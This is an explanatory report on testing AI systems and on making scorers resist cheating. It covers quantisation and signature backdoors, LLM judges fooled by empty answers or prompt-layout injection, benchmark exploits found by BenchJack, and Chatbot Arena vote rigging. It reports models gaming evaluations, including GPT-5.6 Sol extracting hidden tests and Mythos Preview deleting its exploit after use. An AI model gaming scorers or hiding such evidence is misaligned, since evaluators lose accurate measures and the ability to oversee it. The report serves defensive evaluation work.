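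Since the transformer also lost, the convolutional network can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is another likely cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) complicate this explanation in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on a million human games, without self-play, and had them play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained circular groups. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers 23.91% of the time.

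A network can therefore have the weakness without being trained by self-play, presumably because human players rarely form such rings either. Mixing the two kinds of layers seems to help, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and the other defences failed that test.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of circular positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more hand-made examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many variations to cover. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo now also offers transformer networks. The announcement reports stronger analysis but gives no results against circular attacks.

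### Testing the version that users get

A developer can run good tests on the wrong version of a system, for instance the version from before the fine-tuning that revealed the agent backdoor. Two routine steps after training can also change a model's input or behavior.

Most image models accept only pictures of a fixed size, so a program shrinks larger ones first. Some shrinking methods use only a few of the original pixels. For example, a method that reduces a 1,000 × 1,000 picture to 200 × 200 by copying the nearest pixel uses 4% of the original pixels. An attacker who alters only those pixels can control the small picture while the large one looks almost unchanged. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a picture of sheep that turned into a wolf when a standard program shrank it.

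Reviewers should look at the resized version of each picture, and developers should test with the same resizing program that the product uses. Resizing by averaging all the pixels makes it much harder for an attacker to hide content that appears only after resizing, though it may take slightly longer and change the model's accuracy.

The other step is quantisation, which rounds a model's parameters to fewer digits to save memory. Rounding turns many different values into the same one. For example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3 when rounded to the nearest tenth. An attacker can therefore make some changes to the full-precision model without changing the rounded one.

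*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes language models built to behave normally at full precision but misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code, after common forms of compression that round the model's weights. Testing the original download would not have revealed how the compressed copy behaved. Developers should test every format they release, although this multiplies the computing needed, and users who compress a model themselves should repeat the safety tests.

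### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Even a test of the right version can't prove that a model has no backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a developer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. They prove two main results under different assumptions.

The first concerns a tester who can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the company wants. If secure digital signatures exist, no tester with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. For example, if one input in 2¹²⁸ set off the backdoor, a tester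 who tried a billion random inputs per second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding one.

This result applies to any classifier, but someone who could inspect the model might notice the signature check. The second result holds even against testers who can read every parameter and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models built on random features and assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. In these models, the company hides the backdoor in the choice of random numbers. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way.

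The proofs apply to a dishonest trainer who controls the training program. They don't show that an outsider who plants web pages or votes could create such a backdoor. Testing is still useful against the cruder damage that outsiders can cause. But when a supplier has trained the model, passing every test is not evidence that the supplier was honest, and software that scans the finished model for backdoors can't rule them out either. The buyer would need to control or verify the training, including its random numbers, or limit what the model can do if it misbehaves.

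### A test plan

The plan should start with subgroups. For the imagined assistant that runs commands for administrators, these might include languages, operating systems, customers and clusters found by software. With 50 groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would flag two or three groups in each test. Requiring a drop of about 3.3 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. At that threshold, a group that starts at 95% accuracy has to lose roughly 27 points for the drop to be detected with 40 items per group, but only about 6 points with 400. Testing all 50 groups with 400 items each takes 20,000 items, so the developer may have to reserve the larger samples for groups where mistakes are most dangerous.

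Rare inputs need their own tests because random sampling will probably miss them. If one input in 10,000 sets off bad behaviour, 2,000 random inputs have an 82% chance of containing no such inputs. The developer would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. It takes less work to collect unusual inputs deliberately, such as odd file paths, mixed languages and strings that recur in the training data, and check what the assistant does with each.

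Adversarial search looks for failures that nobody has listed. People or another program try to make the system fail, and use the result of each attempt to choose the next. The Go experiments suggest repeating the search after every fix, because the serious flaw appeared only after the researchers had patched the simpler one. Some searches do not require training a new adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, without any training, searches for varied situations in which a game-playing agent does badly. The developer should record the computing and staff time each search used, since finding nothing in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in a month.

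Developers comparing a new version with an earlier one should sort the changed answers by group and subject. Twenty new errors on one subject deserve attention even if the total score has risen. The earlier version should date from before any suspect data arrived, because otherwise both versions may have the same damage. If the amount of training data has also changed, a clean model trained on the same amount makes a better comparison, but it requires another training run.

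Finally, the developer should keep some test items private, so that attackers can't prepare for them and suppliers can't train on them. These items should come from a source that outsiders can't alter, or they may contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Private items become less useful over time, because each time a supplier submits a version and sees its score, it learns a little about how to score well. The developer should therefore limit submissions and regularly replace some items. The scoring code needs separate checks, because a system that can exploit flaws in it will also score well on private items.

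## Building a scorer that resists cheating

Keeping test items private helps little if the tested system can influence the scorer, whether the scorer is a set of tests, an answer key or an LLM judge.

### Who might exploit a scorer

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a high score helps promote a new model, which gives developers a reason to adjust the length or style of the model's answers to suit the judge.

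A rival or saboteur who wants another system to lose needs write access to something the scorer reads, such as the answer key, the judge's instructions or one of the answers under comparison. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, including one from 2024 in which injected instructions made a judge choose the attacker's answer. That study was a research demonstration, and there is little public evidence that rivals have sabotaged a scorer in practice.

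A model can also exploit a scorer without anyone planning it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR counts both as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

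These cases need different defences. Restricting who can edit the answer key stops a saboteur, but it doesn't stop a model from finding the answers while taking the test.

### What a false score does

A false score can mislead buyers and developers even when it is too low, because developers use some benchmarks to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities.

If the scorer also supplies the reward in training, the model learns to produce whatever the scorer accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which an LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The model stopped solving the problems. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only opening phrases, such as an announcement that it would work step by step, which the judge kept accepting as correct.

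The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. In later tests it accepted such empty answers about 67% of the time on average. Suppose a model solves 40% of its training problems, and the judge accepts all its correct solutions and rejects all its wrong ones. Real attempts then get an average reward of 0.40 and empty answers get about 0.67, so training pushes the model towards empty answers.

### Misplaced trust in SWE-bench

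In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, an agent receives a description of a real software problem and has to change the program's code to fix it. The scorer then runs tests on the changed program inside the same container (an isolated software environment) that holds the agent's changes.

Before running the tests, the scorer restores the known test files, so an agent can't cheat by editing them. But it leaves new files in place, and the test program automatically loads some kinds of file. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent could add a file that changes every reported result to a pass. The scorer accepts the report because it was built on the assumption that only the tests could write it.

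Blocking that one file would not fix the underlying mistake, because the scorer would still rely on results produced where the agent can write. A safer design copies the agent's changes into a clean environment and records the results somewhere the changed program cannot reach.

Models can also raise their SWE-bench scores more simply, by copying the official fixes from a project's stored history. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4%, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

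### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for such flaws before anyone runs the benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark works and where the tested system's output enters the scorer. It then searches for eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents. Finally, it tries to build an exploit that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official program and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

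The table gives an example of each class from the audited benchmarks, with a repair based on the researchers' checklist.

| Flaw | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and scorer share an environment | SkillsBench runs both in one container | Run the scorer outside the agent's container |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers | Keep answers out of the agent's reach |
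| The scorer runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench does this with some database answers | Treat answers only as data |
| An LLM judge can mistake an answer for instructions | WebArena does not mark where the answer starts and ends in the judge's prompt | Mark off the answer and remove instructions from it |
| Text matching is too loose | WebArena can accept a long list that happens to contain the right word | Require an exact or near-exact match for short answers |
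| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench does not record a failure when its scorer crashes | Count crashes as failures |
| The scorer trusts output the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file the agent can write in advance | Recalculate the score outside the agent's environment |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | AgentBench gives one container control over others on the same machine | Grant only what each task needs |

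The full checklist has 30 items. Six cover isolation, four cover how the scorer handles input, five cover LLM judges, five cover answer matching, three cover the scoring logic, and five cover permissions. In the remaining two, the benchmark's designers review the scoring code as an attacker would and attack the whole evaluation before release.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing, desktop computing and other agent tasks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked on all 300 database tasks but on none of the other 603.

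Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of risk, because one flaw in a shared scoring program can do more damage than dozens in separate tasks. A shared environment and misplaced trust in the agent's output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores.

Hiding the answers was not always enough to prevent cheating. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning skills, kept its answers in a protected folder, but it had made its test sets by splitting public datasets with a fixed random seed. Anyone with the original data could repeat the split and recover the answers for 74 of the 75 competitions.

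The exploits show that cheating could produce a high score, but they don't show that models earned their published scores this way. BenchJack could study the scoring code in advance, which a tested model usually can't do during a run. But the code for many benchmarks is public, so a developer could study it too, and a model may have seen it in training. The count of 219 flaws is also less certain than the exploit results, because a coding agent can report a flaw that isn't real, whereas a score confirms that an exploit works.

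### Why some repairs failed

Wang and colleagues gave BenchJack's findings to a second coding agent, which repaired the benchmarks. The original exploits then stopped working almost entirely. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, only four repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench checked by engineers, was still highly exploitable.

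The repairs succeeded on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder coding benchmark. These had sounder designs, including better isolation and fixed scoring rules. Repeating the attack and repair up to three times brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks need redesigning, because an agent that shares an environment with the scorer can often get around repairs made inside that environment.

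As with the Go programs, testing only the old attack would have made the repairs look much better than they were. Even when BenchJack finds no more exploits, some may remain. The attacking and repairing agents were both based on Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, so they may have missed some of the same exploits. A person or a different tool should carry out the final attack.

### What LLM judges prefer

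According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time when judging chat assistants, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also lists biases in AI judges, which may favour an answer because of its position, its greater length or its confident tone, or because it came from their own model.

Newer LLM judges are less prone to some of these biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) compared five current judges with two from 2024. On its measure, the older judges had position biases of 37 and 21, while none of the current ones exceeded 6. The current judges also penalise padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. But emotional tone and appeals to authority sway them as much as they swayed the older judges.

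*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the strongest bias was toward formatting. Five judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown features such as headings, bold text and lists. Four of them strongly preferred the markdown. The order of the answers hardly affected any of the judges.

Two people judged 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown simply made the answers easier to read. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose it 53% of the time. With 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 18 percentage points, so chance could explain the smallest gap but not the largest.

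The imagined company that releases whichever version its LLM judge scores highest should therefore compare answers of similar formatting as well as length. Otherwise, its supplier could win by adding headings. Removing all formatting before judging is simple, but it would remove useful tables and lists, so people should judge formatting separately if users care about it.

Adding more judges may not help much, because judges that make the same mistakes can't correct one another by voting. In the October study, whether a rewritten answer changed a judge's decision depended heavily on the question. For changes in emotional tone, the question explained 90% of the variation among LLM judges, and some rewrites fooled almost every judge while others fooled almost none.

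Switching to a different kind of judge can also reintroduce position bias, which the study found in eight specialised judges it calls typed decision models. A developer should repeat the bias tests whenever it changes the judge.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao and colleagues tested whether judges would accept answers that contained no solution, even when the judge could see the correct answer. They used ten such answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

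| Judge | Average over all tests | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained judge, 32 billion parameters | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The paper says that punctuation alone led GPT-4o to accept up to 35% of answers, but its detailed results show that the 35% came from a blank space on school arithmetic questions, while a colon passed 24.4% of the time.

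The researchers trained the last two judges on 160,000 ordinary judgements plus 20,000 examples of empty answers labelled incorrect. They made each empty answer by having a model solve a problem and keeping only its first sentence. None of the training examples matched any of the ten test answers. The smaller judge still agreed with people about ordinary answers as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

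Other fixes were less reliable. Having judges reason before deciding and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing judges only the answer and the reference, without the question, cut the larger model's error on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On one of the two general reasoning sets, its error fell from 51.4% to 4.9%, but on the other only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need the question to tell whether a general reasoning answer is right.

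The judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Position bias has fallen since then, but that doesn't show that current judges reject empty answers. Developers can test whether their own judge does with a few hundred questions. Where every valid answer must contain a number or a choice, a simple program can also reject answers without one before they reach the judge.

### A constant answer that won

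In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues submitted a program that gave the same answer to every question. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that used GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a reference model. The program won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, while the best verified real model had won 57.5%. The program also scored highly on two other benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

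Constant answers written to persuade the judge, for example with self-praise, won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so GPT-4 mistook the fake contents for the real question and answers. This layout alone won 76.8% of comparisons, and adding text found by automated search raised the win rate to 86.5%.

Keeping the benchmark's questions private would not have prevented the cheating, because the researchers designed their text without seeing them. Swapping the order of the answers was no defence either, because they had made the text work whether it came first or second. The length correction raised the win rate above the uncorrected 76.9%, because the answer was short.

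GPT-4 is no longer a current judge, and this particular text may well fail on newer ones. But any judge that receives instructions and answers in one block of text could have the same weakness. Putting markers around the answers helps only if an answer cannot contain the same markers, so the program that builds the prompt should remove or replace any it finds in an answer.

### Three results from one set of tests

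METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it counted cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
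|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it would be less than a day under the first rule and more than a day under the third.

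Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success partly measures how well the model exploits the test. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same agent program. If METR missed some cases, even the lowest figure is too high. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Developers should choose the counting rule before seeing the results and also publish the other two figures.

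### Flaws that nobody planted

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features outside the task.

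The BenchJack paper reverses this finding when it says that the flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were difficult for its model. The roughly 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, which is evidence that the models had seen them in training. It recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in the year after auditing it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

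These flaws can push a score in either direction. Overly strict tests reject correct work, while tests that check too little let incomplete work pass. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests, and others to models guessing or remembering unstated requirements.

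The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings for this reason before the audit.

### Checking a scorer before relying on it

The scorer should run where the tested system can't change files. For a coding task, that means copying the finished work into a fresh environment with the original tests and sending the result to a separate machine. This takes extra setup and computing for every task. To make sabotage harder, the people who maintain the answer key and the judge's instructions should keep hashes of both and have a second person approve changes.

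To remove the answers, developers need to check the project's history, downloaded files and any websites the agent can open, as well as the answer folder. Turning off internet access prevents many leaks, but some tasks require looking things up. For those, developers can allow only the sites each task needs. Developers who split public data into training and test sets should keep the random seed secret, or collect new test data if anyone could match the test items to the published originals.

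Testing the scorer with a do-nothing system is probably the best place to start, because it takes almost no work. The developer submits an empty answer to every task, then a fixed sentence, and investigates any points these answers earn. The BenchJack paper describes the FieldWorkArena benchmark, whose scorer checked only that the last message came from the assistant, so any reply would have passed. Some points may be legitimate. In OSWorld, an agent that immediately declares every task impossible gets 30 of the 369 right, so a score of about 8% shows no ability. The test will not reveal a shared environment, because a system has to exploit that actively.

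After each repair, the developer should also run the scorer on solutions known to be correct, including some written differently from the official one. Otherwise, a scorer that is harder to cheat may also reject honest work, as the strict tests in SWE-bench did.

An LLM judge needs checking against people on both correct and incorrect answers. If it wrongly accepts a share *f* of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share *r* of correct ones, a system with true accuracy *a* gets a measured score of

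m = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

With *a* = 60%, *r* = 5% and *f* = 15%, the measured score is 63%. The developer can recover the true accuracy from (*m* − *f*)/(1 − *r* − *f*), which gives 60%. Estimating *f* to within about five percentage points takes roughly 200 incorrect answers labelled by people.

But this correction assumes that nobody chose the answers to fool the judge. If the system replaces its wrong answers with empty ones that the judge accepts 54% of the time, the measured score rises to 78.6% and the corrected score to 79.5%. The sample that people check should therefore include empty answers, answers with unusual formatting and answers with text that resembles instructions, and the judge's error rate should be measured separately for each type.

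Finally, people should read some of the runs that the scorer marked as successful, because any successful cheating will be among them. If 2% of successes involved cheating, reading 150 at random would give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. It also makes sense to read successes on tasks that seemed almost impossible. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that was not in the task description and came from a later version of the software.

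Reviewers need a record of every action, stored where the agent can't change it, because the finished work may show no sign of cheating. The BenchJack paper cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model deleted its exploit after using it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may have learned to hide it. A fall in detected cheating is therefore not enough reason to stop reading these records.

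## Running rankings based on public votes

Some rankings let the public decide which answers are better, instead of using an answer key or an LLM judge. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project and now belongs to a company called Arena. After the first 240,000 votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the public's choices agreed well with those of expert raters.

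A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side. The site picks the models and hides their names. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or rejects both, and only then sees the names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site calls each comparison a battle. Anyone can vote, so anyone can influence the ranking.

### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant a rating so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is

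W = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site chooses the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. It can therefore rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them.

A model rated 10 points above another would win 51.4% of the votes between them, or 514 to 486 in 1,000 votes, so 29 false votes for the lower-rated model would reverse the order. On a site with about 15 models, where the pair comes up in about one battle in 100, an attacker would need about 2,900 battles to cast those votes. With 190 models drawn evenly, the pair would come up about once in 18,000 battles, and the attacker would need more than 500,000. On a large site, an attacker therefore has to use the two models' battles against many other opponents.

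A result of 514 to 486 is weak evidence even if every vote is honest. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large about 40% of the time. A 10-point Elo gap is two standard errors from zero only after about 4,800 votes.

### Recognising a model and voting for it

To cast a useful false vote, the attacker has to know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested how well hiding the models' names protects the ranking. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its name or maker more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's identity. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's answers to chosen prompts. With the best prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the 22 models with more than 95%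 accuracy.

Half the answers in those tests came from the target model. On a live site, only about one answer in 100 might come from it, so a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of other models' answers would raise about five false alarms for every correct match.

Huang and colleagues estimated how many votes an attack would take by simulating it on 1.7 million past votes from the site. They assumed the attacker could identify the target model with 95% accuracy and would vote only when it seemed to be present.

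| Change in the target's place | False votes | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers summarise this as roughly a thousand votes. They also write that moving a high-ranked model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their detailed results, lifting the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. Models that already have many votes are harder to move.

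Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users. It began adding logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs). At the time, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### How votes on other pairs move a model

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes about 99% of battles, because the platform has more than 190 models and each appears rarely. But the attacker can also use battles between other models to change the target's ranking.

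Suppose the target has beaten model C in 60 of 100 votes, and a rival has beaten C in 62 of 100. The target and the rival have never faced each other in a vote, so their ranks depend on their results against C, and the rival ranks higher. Four false votes for C against the rival cut the rival's share to 62 of 104, or 59.6%, which moves the target ahead even though it was in none of those four battles.

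Min and colleagues tested this idea in simulations that also used about 1.7 million past votes. For each new battle, their program chose the vote that most helped the target. In the easiest setting, where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 new votes raised targets by about 10 places on average. Voting only in battles that included the target raised them by about four. The abstract mentions success with only hundreds of votes, but these larger gains took thousands.

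The attack also got weaker when the attacker could not always recognise the models. The gain fell to between four and six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles. A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier to identify the models. The average gain was five places when the attacker had the full voting history, and three when the attacker had only the published ratings.

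### Shifting the ranking with honest votes

An attacker can also change a model's rank by choosing which prompts to submit. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) identified the language in which each of 55 models ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 battles in that language to a public set of about 100,000. Adding Hungarian battles raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place. This attack works even when every vote is honest, because voters do prefer the model's answers in that language.

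The simulation may overstate the effect. It used each model's best language out of about 40, some of which had as few as 20 battles, and added copies of existing results. A good record in 20 battles can be mostly luck, and the model might not repeat it on new prompts in the same language.

Someone who can enter models can also change the ranking by adding copies of a model that one competitor beats more often than another does. Suppose voters compare every pair of models equally often, so the ratings rank models by average win rate. Model A beats B in 45% of votes, C in 80% and D in 50%. B beats A in 55%, C in 60% and D in 90%. A's average is 58% and B's is 68%. If someone enters two more copies of C, A's average rises to 67% and B's falls to 65%, so A overtakes B even though the votes between them haven't changed.

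In the simulation by Fleisig and colleagues, adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised the target model by up to 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven. Adding copies and chosen prompts together raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than 10.

The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. Moving a model two or three places took false votes equal to less than 2% of the 100,000 votes. The same share of Arena's text ranking, which has more than five million votes, would be about 100,000 false votes. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are easier targets because they would take fewer.

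### Private trials and unequal data

The organiser's rules can also favour some entrants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles and accused Arena of giving a few large companies an advantage. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models.

Their first charge was that these companies could privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the best one's score. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants leading up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten.

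Choosing the highest of several uncertain scores inflates the result. If 27 identical models each have a score with a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. New votes reduce this error, so if the chosen model had 1,000 votes and receives 3,000 more, the error falls to about 5 points.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate much larger gains, in one passage about 100 points from ten variants. Arena objected in a published reply that this figure depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more people vote.

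The researchers also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. A provider allowed to keep the better of two scores could therefore gain several places by chance.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena sees value in helping providers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the higher-scoring version may only be the best at pleasing Arena's voters. New votes do not settle this disagreement, because they come from the same kind of voters.

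In their second charge, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it said the researchers had claimed. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Open-weight and fully open-source models together come to 38.6%.

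To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automatic judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with prompts like Arena's, but it doesn't measure how many places a company would gain in the public ranking.

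### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. This puzzled some users, who did not find it better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and promised stricter rules. Even if every vote was honest, the score was for a model that users could not get. Neither bot detection nor identity checks on voters would have caught this.

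### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in the version online in late October 2026, still lets providers test several unreleased variants, capacity permitting. Arena shares the results privately with the provider, which can withdraw a variant. The rules therefore omit two of the main changes Singh and colleagues asked for: publishing every private score and setting a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time.

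Arena now also requires a company that launches a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and it removes the model from the ranking if they differ. Models must now stay available for at least 30 days, and Arena lists every model it retires from battles. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that it dropped without notice. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let providers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the October version no longer mentions this.

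Arena now marks every model it tested privately as "preliminary" after release, until the model has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only for providers that tested more than ten models at once. Arena no longer specifies in its rules how many votes are enough.

Arena also says it reweights battles so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings. Reweighting does not remove the luck in picking the best variant or equalize how much data each company receives.

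### What the defences cost honest voters

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into building the classifier, obtaining accounts and starting battles. They estimate the classifier's cost at $440, or about $2.20 for each of 200 prompts. The table applies these figures to the attack that moved a model from second place to first, with an assumed cost of $1 per account.

| Defence | Approximate cost of the attack |
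|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| Accounts limited to 100 battles | $890 |
| Accounts limited to 10 battles | $4,940 |
| A new prompt for every vote | $1,500 |
| A new prompt for every battle | $99,000 |

**Accounts and limits.** Logging in takes honest voters little time, but losing their anonymity may change what they ask. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could limit each account to the median number of battles that users start, but half of honest users would want more than that. Rejecting repeated prompts makes the attack far more expensive, but honest people repeat prompts too. Singh and colleagues found that about 20% of the prompts Cohere received from the site were duplicates or near-duplicates.

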